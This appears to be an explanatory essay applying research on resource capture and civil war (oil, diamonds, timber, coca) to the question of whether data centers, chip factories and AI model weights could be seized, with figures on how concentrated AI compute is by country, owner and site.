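# Whether data centers, chip factories and AI model weights can be captured like oil fields and diamond mines

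## What makes a resource easy to capture

Resource capture is the taking of a source of wealth, or the income from it, by someone other than its owner: a rebel band, an invading army, a thief, or the owner's own government. How much the captor gains depends largely on the physical form of the wealth. A miner usually needs only a pick, a shovel, a sieve and labor to get diamonds out of a riverbed, and a smuggler in trouble can swallow the stones (Snyder 2004, *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*). An offshore oil platform earns far more, but a rebel who reached one by boat would still need engineers, tankers and a willing buyer. Anyone with a gun can take one farmer's sacks of coffee, but the income of a coffee region comes from thousands of small farms and lasts only as long as the farmers keep picking.

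Political scientists and economists developed terms for these differences in the early 2000s, mostly to explain civil wars and bad government in countries that export raw materials. The terms also apply, though imperfectly, to the data centers, chip factories, chips and trained models behind artificial intelligence.

### Rent

Economists define rent as income from an asset above what it takes to keep the asset in use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, lifting and shipping it costs $20, including a normal profit for the company. The other $50 is rent. A captor can take all $50 and the oil will still flow, because the remaining $20 pays everyone needed to produce and ship it. If he takes much more, those people will stop doing the work.

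Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, counts a country as petroleum-rich when oil, gas and coal yield at least $100 of rent per inhabitant a year. In 1999, 28 countries were above that line, ranging from Uzbekistan at $111 to Kuwait at $7,422. Venables (2016) notes in *Using Natural Resources for Development* that the state owns what lies under the ground in almost every country except the United States. Whoever takes over the government therefore gains a claim on much of the rent without having to seize the wells.

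### Concentrated and scattered, near and far

A point-source resource comes from a few sites that a small group can control, while a diffuse resource comes from a wide area and the work of many people. *Mineral Resource Abundance and Violent Political Conflict* traces the idea of "point" rents to the economic geographer Richard Auty, who tied them to commodities that take a lot of capital to produce. A deep mine, for example, costs so much to open that few people can own one, so the income goes to a small group.

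The geographer Philippe Le Billon applied the distinction between point and diffuse resources to the study of war. In *The Political Ecology of War* (2001), he tried to explain how armed groups funded themselves in the 1990s, after Cold War sponsors cut their support, and found many of them living off oil, timber and gems. He added a second distinction, between near and distant resources, in which distance is political as much as spatial. His later chapter *The Geography of "Resource Wars"* (2005) defines a distant resource as one that lies along a porous border, or among people whom the government has shut out or who oppose it.

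Crossing the two contrasts gives four situations, and Le Billon expects a different kind of fight in each:

- Point-source and near the center of power: a coup, or a war for control of the state. Congo-Brazzaville's oil is one of his examples.
- Point-source and distant: secession, as with the copper of Bougainville, an island of Papua New Guinea.
- Diffuse and near: peasant or mass rebellion, as over cropland in Guatemala.
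- Diffuse and distant: warlords, as in the diamond fields of Angola.

The reasoning behind the grid is better than the grid itself. Rebels can rarely run an oil field themselves, and oil companies want to sign with a recognized government. Rebels who want oil money have to become a government, either by taking the capital or by founding a new state around the field. A warlord can sell diamonds from a remote riverbed without becoming a government, so he can fund himself for years without winning the war. Le Billon says that resources make some conflicts more likely but do not determine them.

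Economists drew the same distinction when trying to explain why growth collapsed in so many developing countries after the commodity shocks of the 1970s, and why some suffered more than others. *The Varieties of Resource Experience* (Isham, Woolcock and colleagues, 2005) reports that in countries that relied mainly on point-source exports, yearly growth per person fell from 3.08% in 1957–74 to 0.51% in 1975–97. In countries with diffuse exports, it fell only from 2.03% to 1.60%. The paper attributes the difference to institutions. It argues that a state that can live off a few easily controlled sites has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to answer to them or to build a competent administration, and that it then copes badly when prices drop.

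The evidence for the middle step is mixed. When Isham and colleagues averaged scores for institutional quality, the types of resource exporter hardly differed. In regressions that also allowed for income, language, schooling and similar factors, heavier reliance on point-source exports went with worse scores on all six measures they tested. For the question of capture, though, their classification of exports is more useful than their regressions, especially the cases that were hard to classify. Coffee and cocoa fitted neither the point-source nor the diffuse class. Both plantations and small family farms grow them, and even a smallholder can't move his trees, so a government can require all growers to sell to a marketing board and take its cut there, even when production is spread across many farms.

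Diamonds are also hard to classify. Isham and colleagues list them with copper as point-source minerals, while Le Billon counts riverbed diamonds as diffuse resources. Le Billon's classification is more useful for working out who can take them, because people can dig diamonds from a riverbed with a shovel, but it takes a mining company to extract what may be identical stones from a volcanic pipe.

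### Lootable, obstructable, seizable

How easily a resource can be captured depends on more than how concentrated it is. In a 2003 chapter, *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds*, the political scientist Michael Ross proposed two further tests to explain why some resources fund rebels and others mostly fund governments. A resource is lootable if individuals or small unskilled teams can extract it and carry it off. It is obstructable if a few lightly armed people can easily block it on its way to the user. Both terms were already in use, including in Renner's *The Anatomy of Resource Wars* (2002), which Ross had reviewed in draft. Renner gives clear examples of both properties. A few fighters with chainsaws and trucks can turn a forest into steady revenue, but offshore oil is practically out of their reach. In Colombia and Sudan, rebels who could not have run an oil field extorted money from governments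 and oil companies by bombing pipelines or threatening to.

Snyder defines lootable resources as those with high value and low economic barriers to entry, which makes price part of the definition. Ross's definition leaves price out, so it works better if the money is to be counted separately.

An asset is seizable if someone can take it by force or decree and it keeps yielding value to the new holder. The second condition matters more. Retained output is the share of the earlier output that continues after capture. It depends on complementary inputs, meaning whatever else the asset needs to produce value, such as staff, spare parts, software, power and customers. Mines and oil fields tend to have high retained output because a company can't move the deposit. When a war reaches the site, Le Billon observes, extractive companies generally try to keep their access by paying whoever is in power,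 whether that means a few dollars at a checkpoint or a multimillion-dollar concession. A company that stays keeps supplying the complementary inputs, so the captor doesn't have to find them elsewhere.

Whether a resource can be captured also depends on who is trying to capture it. During Angola's civil war, the government in Luanda controlled all the offshore oil. The rebel movement UNITA could not reach the wells, and only a recognized government had access to the oil trade. UNITA instead sold diamonds through smugglers, traders and jewelers who did not require such recognition.

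A group may also be able to stop production without capturing the resource. The Panguna copper and gold mine on Bougainville had supplied nearly half of Papua New Guinea's export earnings for twenty years when a local landowner, Francis Ona, and his allies turned against the mine over pollution in the late 1980s. They blew up several of its electricity poles with explosives stolen from the mining company, and the mine soon closed. This met one of Ona's demands, which also included $11 billion in compensation and independence for the island, but it left neither him nor anyone else with income from the copper.

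Institutions, as well as physical traits, affect how easy a resource is to capture. *Resource Curse or Not* (Boschini, Pettersson and Roine, 2007) defines appropriability as how easily someone can divert the income from a resource, and splits it into two kinds. Technical appropriability depends on how valuable the resource is and how easily people can store, move and sell it. Institutional appropriability depends on the laws and officials around it. The paper argues that institutions matter most where the resource is technically easiest to take.

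Sierra Leone had riverbed diamonds throughout the 17-year rule of Siaka Stevens, who handed power peacefully to a successor he had picked. From 1991 the same diamonds helped pay for the country's collapse into war. Snyder explains the difference by who controlled the income. A ruler would like a monopoly but can't get one over goods that anybody can dig up, so he offers private miners and traders protection or legal cover in return for a share. If no such deal is available, Snyder argues, he would rather shut down the trade than leave the money to people who might use it against him. Similarly, an owner who expects to lose an asset may prefer making it useless to letting an enemy have it.

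### Five resources, four tests

The table shows the results of each test for oil, both kinds of diamond, timber and coca (the leaf used to make cocaine). Oil has two rows because its results depend on its location.

| Resource | Where it comes from | Lootable | Obstructable | Seizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore oil | A few sites | No, apart from some theft | Highly, along pipelines | By a recognized government |
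| Offshore oil | A few sites | No | Hardly | By a recognized government |
| Deep-mined diamonds | A few sites | Not the mine, though thieves can carry off finished stones | Partly, at the mine | By a holder who can run a mine |
| River diamonds | A wide area | Yes | Hardly | Loosely: gunmen can hold the fields but can't watch every digger |
| Timber | A wide area | Yes | Fairly, on roads and rivers | Yes, while the trees last |
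| Coca | A wide area | Yes | Hardly in transit, though aircraft can spray the fields | Through the farmers, with protection and guaranteed prices |

These are judgments, and so are the ratings by Le Billon that several entries rely on. He rated how far rebels can exploit, steal or extort each resource, adapting the ratings from work by Auty and an interview with a campaigner at Global Witness, a group that investigates the trade in conflict resources.

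One trait in the table is a poor guide to another. Onshore and offshore oil match on every test except obstruction, where they are near opposites. Timber and river diamonds are both scattered and lootable, but a roadblock stops a logging truck and does little to stop a diamond in someone's pocket. Price is also a poor guide to how easily rebels can exploit a resource. By Le Billon's figures, oil in the 1990s fetched about 12 cents a kilogram where it was produced and timber about 10 cents, yet he rates rebels' ability to exploit timber as medium and onshore oil as low. Diamonds from volcanic pipes cost as much per kilogram as the best river diamonds, about $500,000, but he rates rebels' ability to exploit them as low and river diamonds as high.

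Only the first two columns of the table vary together. Every concentrated resource listed is hard to loot, and every scattered one is easy. This looks more like a fact about geology and farming than a rule, and deep-mined diamonds hint at how it could fail, since a small gang couldn't loot the mine but could steal a tray of sorted stones.

### The AI assets

The comparison with oil fields and diamond mines fails for AI chips, because their production is extremely concentrated but the chips themselves are portable. A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon wafers in a long series of steps, using machines that very few companies can build or service. The packaged product is an AI chip, a processor specialized in the arithmetic that AI models need. A single chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and one person can carry it. A data center houses thousands of these chips and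 supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Several data centers on one site that share power and network links form a campus. Compute is the processing capacity they provide. Developers use compute to train a model, which produces its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. They use more compute for inference, which means running the model to answer requests.

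Model weights have no counterpart among minerals because they are non-rival, meaning that a thief who copies the file leaves the owner's copy intact. An AI company combines all these resources but may own few of them. It can rent its data centers from one firm, which bought chips that a second firm designed and a third manufactured. The company itself brings researchers, software, contracts and paying customers, which are complementary inputs as defined above. The key question is whether these would stay with a captor, as an oil company's engineers often do.

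### Counting the gain

One line of arithmetic helps to keep the comparison honest:

expected gain = p × Σ s(t)R(t)/(1+r)^t − C

The formula is an accounting device. Nobody has estimated it from data, and it predicts nothing on its own, but to use it, anyone who calls an asset a prize has to say where the money would come from. The letter p is the chance that the capture succeeds. R(t) is the asset's yearly income before capture, net of running costs and carried forward to year t after the takeover. The retained output, s(t), ranges from 0 if the asset has stopped working in year t to 1 if it works as well as ever. The sign Σ means adding up the years. The discount rate, r, expresses how much less the captor values money that arrives later. C is the cost of the attempt, including retaliation such as sanctions, a counterattack or investors who never return.

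Suppose an asset earns 100 a year and its captor has a discount rate of 10%. If the asset runs perfectly forever after capture, its discounted earnings total 1,000. If its output halves every year for lack of parts and staff, they total about 83. If the attack costs 60 and has an even chance of success, the captor expects to gain 440 in the first case and lose 18 in the second, and the only difference between the two cases is s(t).

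A high discount rate can similarly reduce the asset's value. A warlord who doubts that he will hold the place for long might count next year's money at half its value, which makes r equal to 1. The perfectly running asset is then worth 100 to him instead of 1,000. This is one reason lootable goods such as diamonds, which can be sold at once, suit people with short horizons.

Using s(t) in the formula overstates the captor's income from anything expensive to operate, because income falls by more than half if output halves and running costs don't. The terms also move together, since a larger force raises both p and C. For extortion, the victim's payments replace s(t)R(t), because the captor never runs the asset. For a copied file, R(t) has to be what the thief can earn from the copy, which may have little to do with what the owner earns from the original. The formula also leaves out the motive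 of a government that wants only to deprive a rival and may be content with an s(t) of zero.

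## What oil fields and diamond mines show about capture and conflict

If people start civil wars partly to capture wealth, such wars should be more common in countries with more wealth to take. Ross tested this for wars that began between 1960 and 1999. Many earlier researchers, including Ross himself, had measured resource wealth by dividing a country's resource exports by its national income. War can raise that ratio even if oil production doesn't increase, because manufacturers can move abroad and oil wells can't. A country with weak courts might also attract few factories and suffer many rebellions, so a high ratio would be correlated with war even if oil played no part. Ross instead used the rent from oil, gas and coal per inhabitant, and the value of diamond production per inhabitant.

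### Counting civil wars

An otherwise average country with no fuel rent had a 0.92% chance of a civil war starting in a given year. At $1,000 of rent per inhabitant, roughly the level of Venezuela or Gabon, the chance was 1.8%. Diamonds mattered less. The risk rose from 0.91% with no production to 0.98% at $170 per inhabitant, about Namibia's level in the late 1990s. An oil find can also make people richer, and richer countries have fewer civil wars. By Ross's estimates, $1,000 of new rent that raised average income by $1,000 would leave the risk at 1.32%. If the country invested the money well enough to raise average income by $2,150, the added risk would disappear.

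The estimate of a doubled risk is based on few wars. About 90 civil wars began in those four decades, 29 of them in petroleum-rich states and 12 in states that produced at least $1 of diamonds per inhabitant. When Ross left out two wars in Iran, in 1978 and 1979, the correlation between onshore fuel and war was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for deep-mined diamonds also lost significance without the Democratic Republic of Congo, where four of the seven wars in countries with such mines took place. Ross writes in one place that the oil result survives without Russia and in another that it doesn't.

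Ross also looked at how long wars last and found that the amount of oil or diamonds a country produced made no detectable difference. The only resource measure reliably associated with longer wars was political scientist James Fearon's record of whether the rebels themselves sold contraband such as gemstones, timber or drugs. Wars in which they did lasted 16.6 years on average, compared with 7.5 years for other wars.

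That gap doesn't prove that contraband prolongs wars, since rebels who survive longer also have more time to build smuggling networks. Rebels in Angola had fought for ten years before they sold large quantities of contraband, and those in Colombia for almost twenty.

### Who can reach the wells and the diamonds

River diamonds are easier to loot than deep-mined ones, so if ease of looting matters, they should be more dangerous. *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) broadly supports this. It found that river diamonds raised the risk of a new ethnic war, but not of other wars, while deep mines made ethnic wars less likely. *The Spoils of Nature* (Lujala, 2010) put the risk of a new conflict 40% higher in countries that produce river diamonds.

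Ross got nearly the opposite result. In his data, deep-mined diamonds were correlated with eight of nine measures of civil war, and river diamonds only with separatist war. Even the correlation with separatist war is suspicious, because none of the eight separatist regions in diamond-producing countries had any diamonds. The results differ partly because Ross used the value of the diamonds, while Lujala and colleagues recorded only whether a country produced each kind. But with only 12 wars to study, better measurement can't settle much. Ross also noticed that river diamonds seemed to matter more after 1985, when wars broke out in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Angola and the Central African Republic, none of which had deep mines in production.

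The results for oil are more consistent. Lujala found that onshore production raises the risk of a new conflict, but offshore production doesn't. Since a government can spend the revenue equally well in either case, Lujala attributes the difference to rebels being able to reach wells on land much more easily than wells at sea. *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, a VoxEU column, describes a related pattern when prices rise. In countries where oil comes mostly from land, windfalls were followed by more and stronger rebel groups. Where more than about 60% of the oil was offshore, windfalls reduced conflict on average.

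Ross also found that onshore fuel was the more reliable predictor, but in his data offshore fuel was associated with wars for control of the national government. He could not determine how much of a country's oil came from each place, so if a country had both kinds, he counted its entire fuel rent under both headings. This makes the two harder to compare, but offshore oil may still make the government itself worth fighting for.

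Location within a country matters as well. Lujala found that conflicts lasted twice as long when the resources lay inside the area of fighting, while resources elsewhere in the country had no effect on duration. In *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, Lujala (2009) found that conflicts were also deadlier when there was gem mining or oil or gas production inside the fighting zone, and less deadly when there was oil and gas production outside it. None of the resources made a difference to how deadly conflicts were when measured for whole countries. National totals of oil or diamonds are therefore a poor measure of what the fighters could get.

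### Following prices

Countries with oil differ from countries without it in more ways than statistical controls can cover. Later researchers often used changes in world prices, which a local militia can't set, and compared places that produce a commodity with places that don't.

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) tried to separate two opposing effects of income on violence in Colombia's civil war. Higher wages give a potential fighter more to lose by leaving his job, which they call the opportunity cost effect. More income within reach of gunmen gives them more to gain by violence, which they call the rapacity effect. Coffee and oil, Colombia's two largest exports, made a good comparison because coffee needs many workers and oil needs few.

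When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose most in the municipalities that grew the most coffee. When oil prices rose, both violence and municipal government revenue increased in the oil region. A rise in a commodity's price is dangerous when the money goes to whoever controls the site, but it can reduce violence when much of the money goes to people who might otherwise fight.

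Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, extended the method to all of Africa. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers across and recorded whether each square had an active mine and any political violence in each year from 1997 to 2010. They then tested whether violence increased in a mining square when the world price of its main mineral rose. They compared each square with itself in other years, controlling for events that affected the whole country in a given year, such as an election or a drought.

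A one-standard-deviation rise in price increased the yearly chance of violence in a mining area from 16.9% to 22.5%. Berman and colleagues estimate that the long rise in mineral prices over those years accounts for 14–24% of the average violence in African countries. They count riots and protests as violence, so their estimate does not measure how many civil wars minerals caused.

Using records of who won each battle, they also found that a rebel group that conquered a mining area went on to fight about three times as much as before, including in other parts of the country. A group that wins a mine may already be gaining strength, which could explain some of the increase. But they found a similar effect in the price data. When minerals from a group's ethnic homeland became more valuable, its fighting spread beyond the homeland.

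These groups did not need to run the mines. In 2003 and 2004, the mining company AngloGold Ashanti wanted to explore the Mongbwalu gold mining area, in the Ituri district of eastern Congo, and gave money and transport to the militia that controlled it. Across Africa, violence after mineral price rises occurred mainly around foreign-owned mines, though less around those whose owners followed corporate responsibility codes. Countries with less corrupt institutions also had less violence when prices rose, while democracy and the rule of law made little difference.

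Other researchers found no such effects. Bazzi and Blattman concluded in 2014 that even large price shocks in high-risk countries don't start new conflicts. Berman and colleagues suspect that studies of whole countries miss effects confined to one region, such as the Niger Delta in Nigeria. High prices may also draw fighters toward the mines from elsewhere, which would increase local violence without increasing the national total.

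Blair, Christensen and Rudkin's *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020) tried to reconcile these results by pooling them. From 3,346 search results, they kept 46 studies that used price changes beyond the control of anyone in the conflict, and they could put 88 estimates from 37 of them on a common scale. The table gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. The second column is an average over the studies in the sample. The third allows the true effect to differ between settings, so it is the better guide to places that nobody has studied.

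| Commodity | Average in the sample | If true effects vary | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) | 88 |
| Farm goods | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) | 45 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 | 13 |
| Minerals dug by hand | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) | 16 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) | 4 |

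When Blair and colleagues pooled all commodities, they found that prices had no effect on conflict, because the effects of farm goods and oil cancel out. Even small estimates can imply large changes in conflict. Coffee prices rose by 190% between 1993 and 1998, and the estimate for farm goods implies that this reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. Oil is the only commodity whose effect is clearly significant in both columns. Four estimates are too few to show that commercial mines are safe.

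Bananas and Afghan wheat are exceptions among farm goods. Higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms did. In Afghanistan, where wheat takes a lot of capital to grow by local standards, higher wheat prices also went with more conflict.

### Money for rebels, a prize for rulers

A correlation between oil and war doesn't show why people fought. Ross compared several explanations by working out which kinds of resource would be linked to which kinds of war if each explanation were true.

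Rebels may fight because resources pay for their weapons. The evidence supports this explanation better for wars already under way than for the outbreak of war. River diamonds are the easiest resource in Ross's data for rebels to sell, yet they were associated with the outbreak of war on only one of his nine measures. Once fighting had begun, captured mines and nearby resources were associated with wider or longer conflict. Blair and colleagues note that some rebels have also raised money by selling rights to resources they had not yet captured. But a new group with no territory has little to offer a buyer.

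Another explanation is that rebels fight for control of a government because it is rich. In Ross's data, wars for control of the government were associated with fuel and deep-mined diamonds, which bring in large state revenues, and with rises in the oil price. But he found no consistent sign of more wars where governments took a larger share of the economy, as there should have been if any large state revenue attracted rebels. He also didn't find more wars where governments got more of their money from sources other than taxes. Only revenue from fuel and diamonds seemed to matter, a pattern he calls odd. This leaves little support for assuming that a new source of state income would have the same effect as oil.

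Ross found the best support for the idea that oil leads to war by encouraging secession. People in a region with oil may expect to be richer if they don't have to share it, and separatist wars were associated with onshore fuel but not offshore fuel. Of the 22 separatist wars that began in petroleum-producing countries, 13 were in regions that had some of the petroleum. But only three of the 13, in Iran, Iraq and Angola, were in countries that earned at least $100 of fuel rent per inhabitant when the war began. Pakistan earned about $3 per inhabitant when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, so that war was probably not over oil.

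The remaining explanation resembles the one Isham and colleagues gave for poor growth. A state that lives off resource income may never build the administration it needs, in this case to keep order when a rebellion starts. Ross found partial support for this, but price studies can hardly test it because they measure what happens soon after a price change, and a civil service takes much longer to decay.

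### When lootable wealth paid for order

Some countries have had plenty of lootable wealth and little disorder. Snyder explains this by who gets the income, and he distinguishes four arrangements: private extraction, where miners or traders keep everything; public extraction, where the ruler has a monopoly; joint extraction, where the two sides share the income; and no extraction.

Each side would most like to keep all the income, but joint extraction is both sides' second choice. A deal is therefore possible, particularly if the ruler can credibly threaten to stop the trade.

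In Sierra Leone, Siaka Stevens made such a deal with Lebanese diamond dealers. They had capital and contacts abroad, but as non-citizens they could not run for office and were easy to threaten. Within five years of his taking power, their share of the country's dealing licenses rose from 15% to 78%, and government troops suppressed their competitors. In return, the dealers helped pay for imports, police barracks and budget shortfalls.

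The arrangement broke down because the dealers became rich enough to hire their own armed men, while Stevens, who feared a coup, kept the regular army at about 2,000 soldiers. His successor, Joseph Momoh, took office in 1985 and never got control of the network. In 1988 official diamond exports were $22,000, while the Lebanese syndicates shipped an estimated $250 million worth. Momoh could not pay his soldiers, and the army disintegrated when rebels invaded from Liberia in 1991.

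In Burma, by contrast, the government sought ceasefires by letting insurgents keep their drug trade. Opium had financed many of the roughly 25 ethnic armies along the country's borders. After the military government crushed student protests in the late 1980s, thousands of students fled to these areas, and the government wanted to prevent them from allying with the insurgents. It offered the insurgents ceasefires that let them continue the trade in their own zones. Opium production more than doubled between 1986 and 1996.

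The government then took its share, partly by letting people legalize unexplained wealth for a flat 25% payment, which brought in an estimated $100 million. So a boom in a lootable resource helped to end several insurgencies, but it also made the dictatorship more secure. The settlement did not last, and Burma, now Myanmar, has been in widespread civil war since the army's 2021 coup.

Snyder also names Botswana, Africa's leading diamond exporter and a stable democracy, but he doesn't examine its history. Botswana is a weak example of his point because most of its diamonds come from large mines in volcanic pipes, which a government can supervise far more easily than riverbeds.

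Another weakness in his argument is that a strong government may be good both at collecting a share of the diamonds and at preventing rebellion, in which case the sharing arrangement mattered less than he supposes. Comparing two countries can't show which explanation is right, and Snyder acknowledges that few researchers have collected systematic data on such arrangements. Still, the same riverbeds and poppy fields were there during decades of order and decades of war, so the resource alone can't have determined the outcome.

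### Geology and control

Some of these findings depend on facts about minerals that don't apply to computing equipment. Lujala found that oil and gas reserves lengthened nearby wars even where production had not begun. A deposit will still be there when the fighting stops, so an armed group can reasonably fight for income that is decades away. An unbuilt data center offers no such future income, and the equipment in an existing one ages.

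Secession also depends on geology, because a region that breaks away keeps the oil beneath it. Mining companies keep paying armed groups partly because they have to operate where the ore is. A company that can serve its customers from somewhere else has less reason to pay.

Other findings depend on who can control a site and its income. Onshore and offshore wells can produce the same oil for the same buyers, but they differ in who can reach them. A banana plantation's income is easier to take than a smallholding's, and the plantation employs fewer people for each dollar earned, even though both grow the same fruit. These results could apply to any site that earns a lot with few workers, provided that an armed group or a ruler can collect the income.

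Joint extraction can also happen without a mineral deposit. It requires a ruler who can stop the business and owners who would rather share the income than lose it all. A government that licenses data centers and can cut off their electricity may be able to demand a share of their income without seizing the buildings.

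## How concentrated computing power, chip production and model weights are

One country holds about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and five companies own about 70% of it, but the largest single site has perhaps 4%. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips. Which figure matters depends on who is trying to seize these assets, because a government can give orders to every company on its territory but a militia can take only the building it can reach.

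### Countries

The United States had about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The paper adds that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large, publicly known concentration of AI chips.

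Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, gives nearly the same shares for May 2025. This only weakly confirms the Carnegie figures, because they probably come from the same data. Epoch AI's database, *GPU clusters*, covered only 10–20% of world capacity, though Epoch AI considered the overall distribution representative. It has since retired the database.

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. It is close to 0 when many holders have tiny shares and reaches 1 when one holder has everything. The table applies it to countries' shares of AI compute and of oil production, using approximate 2023 figures for oil.

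| AI compute | Share | Squared | Oil production | Share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 0.563 | United States | 22% | 0.048 |
| China | 14% | 0.020 | Saudi Arabia | 11% | 0.012 |
| All others | 11% | at most 0.012 | Russia | 11% | 0.012 |
| | | | Canada | 6% | 0.004 |
| | | | China | 5% | 0.003 |
| | | | Iraq, Brazil, Iran and the UAE | 4% each | 0.006 together |
| | | | All others | 29% | at most 0.009 |
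| **Index** | | **0.58–0.59** | **Index** | | **about 0.09** |

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same concentration. AI compute is as concentrated as if 1.7 countries shared it equally, and oil production as if 11 did. Better data probably would not reverse this ranking. Even if the United States held only 60% of compute, its share alone would add 0.36 to the compute index, four times the entire index for oil.

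The index is a poor guide to where people will fight. Iraq's share of world oil adds less than 0.002 to it, but oil pays for most of the Iraqi state. A rebel or coup plotter cares how large the resource is compared with the rest of his country's economy. By that standard, the United States depends little on compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on it in 2026, only about 2% of national income.

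Squaring the shares also gives small holders almost no weight, even if they could do a lot of harm. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country with a single-digit share of world compute could do real harm to others if it could credibly take that share offline, much as OPEC members can with oil. The table also compares shares of a year's oil output with shares of a stock of installed machines.

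### Owners

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.

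If the other four companies were equal in size, the five together would contribute about 0.12 to a Herfindahl index of owners. Ownership is therefore only a little more concentrated than oil production is among countries. The index for compute was much higher by country than by owner because all five owners are American and keep much of their equipment in the United States. Concentrated ownership would be little help to a foreign attacker, but a US government seeking control of most AI compute would have to deal with only a handful of companies.

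Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, well below the 14% that Phillips-Robins and colleagues place in China. The two figures come from different data, and the ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Most chips Chinese companies own are probably in China, so the share located there may be closer to 5% than to 14%. Which figure is used barely affects the index, since even 14% contributes only 0.02.

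States own most of the oil in the ground, while private owners hold a growing share of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that the private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Outside investors may also own part of a data center, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. Someone who took over an AI developer would therefore get contracts for compute rather than the machines themselves, and the cloud companies might refuse to honor those contracts.

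### Sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of each campus from satellite images, permits and company statements. It often counts the cooling units and their fans, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building. When it knows how many chips a site has, it uses the more reliable method of multiplying that number by the power each chip draws. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

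The table shows the five largest campuses by IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone. For scale, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

| Campus | Owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
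| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The power and capacity figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that changes almost weekly. In September 2026 it estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still used that figure in early November and ranked New Carlisle first. Given the margin of error, the order of the top two means little. Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Abilene draws less power than New Carlisle but can do more calculations because its chips are more efficient.

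The database covers 99 campuses with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest, shown in the table, have 28% of it. Epoch AI estimates that its tracked sites hold about 45% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. If power is a fair stand-in for compute, the five largest campuses have about an eighth of the world total, so an attacker who destroyed all five would badly hurt the companies that use them but leave about seven-eighths of the world's AI compute running.

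Even so, a single campus holds a great deal of wealth. Epoch AI's cost model estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, including about $32 billion for equipment that someone could, in principle, load onto trucks.

Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and it estimates that computing capacity doubles every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, New Carlisle 1,925 and a Stargate campus in New Mexico 1,750. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America has 80% of the planned power in the giant projects that companies proposed in 2025.

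### Why training favors large sites

Training a large model is one calculation spread over thousands of chips. Groups of chips work through different batches of data and calculate how the model's weights should change. They must combine their results before the next step can begin, so one slow link can delay them all. A model too big for one chip needs even better links, because the chips that hold its parts have to exchange intermediate results many times within each step.

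Distance makes this harder. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. A signal can cross a 200-meter hall and return in two millionths of a second, but the round trip between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes 5,000 times as long. Long-distance links also carry less data. Suppose each site has to send a two-byte correction for each of a model's trillion weights. Each site then sends 2 terabytes per exchange, which takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. If the calculation between exchanges takes only a few seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

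Engineers can reduce the traffic between sites. If each site in the example trained alone for 100 steps before sharing its corrections, the traffic would fall by 99%, though the sites' versions of the model would drift apart in the meantime and might learn less from the same data. Developers can also pay for more fiber. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. A developer who lost a single large site could therefore train across several smaller ones, though this would take more time and money.

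The need for electricity also leads companies to build large sites, up to a point. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center and found that a year's delay would cost an American project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it about $441 million. A company that finds a site with plenty of power and a quick permit therefore has good reason to put as many chips there as it can.

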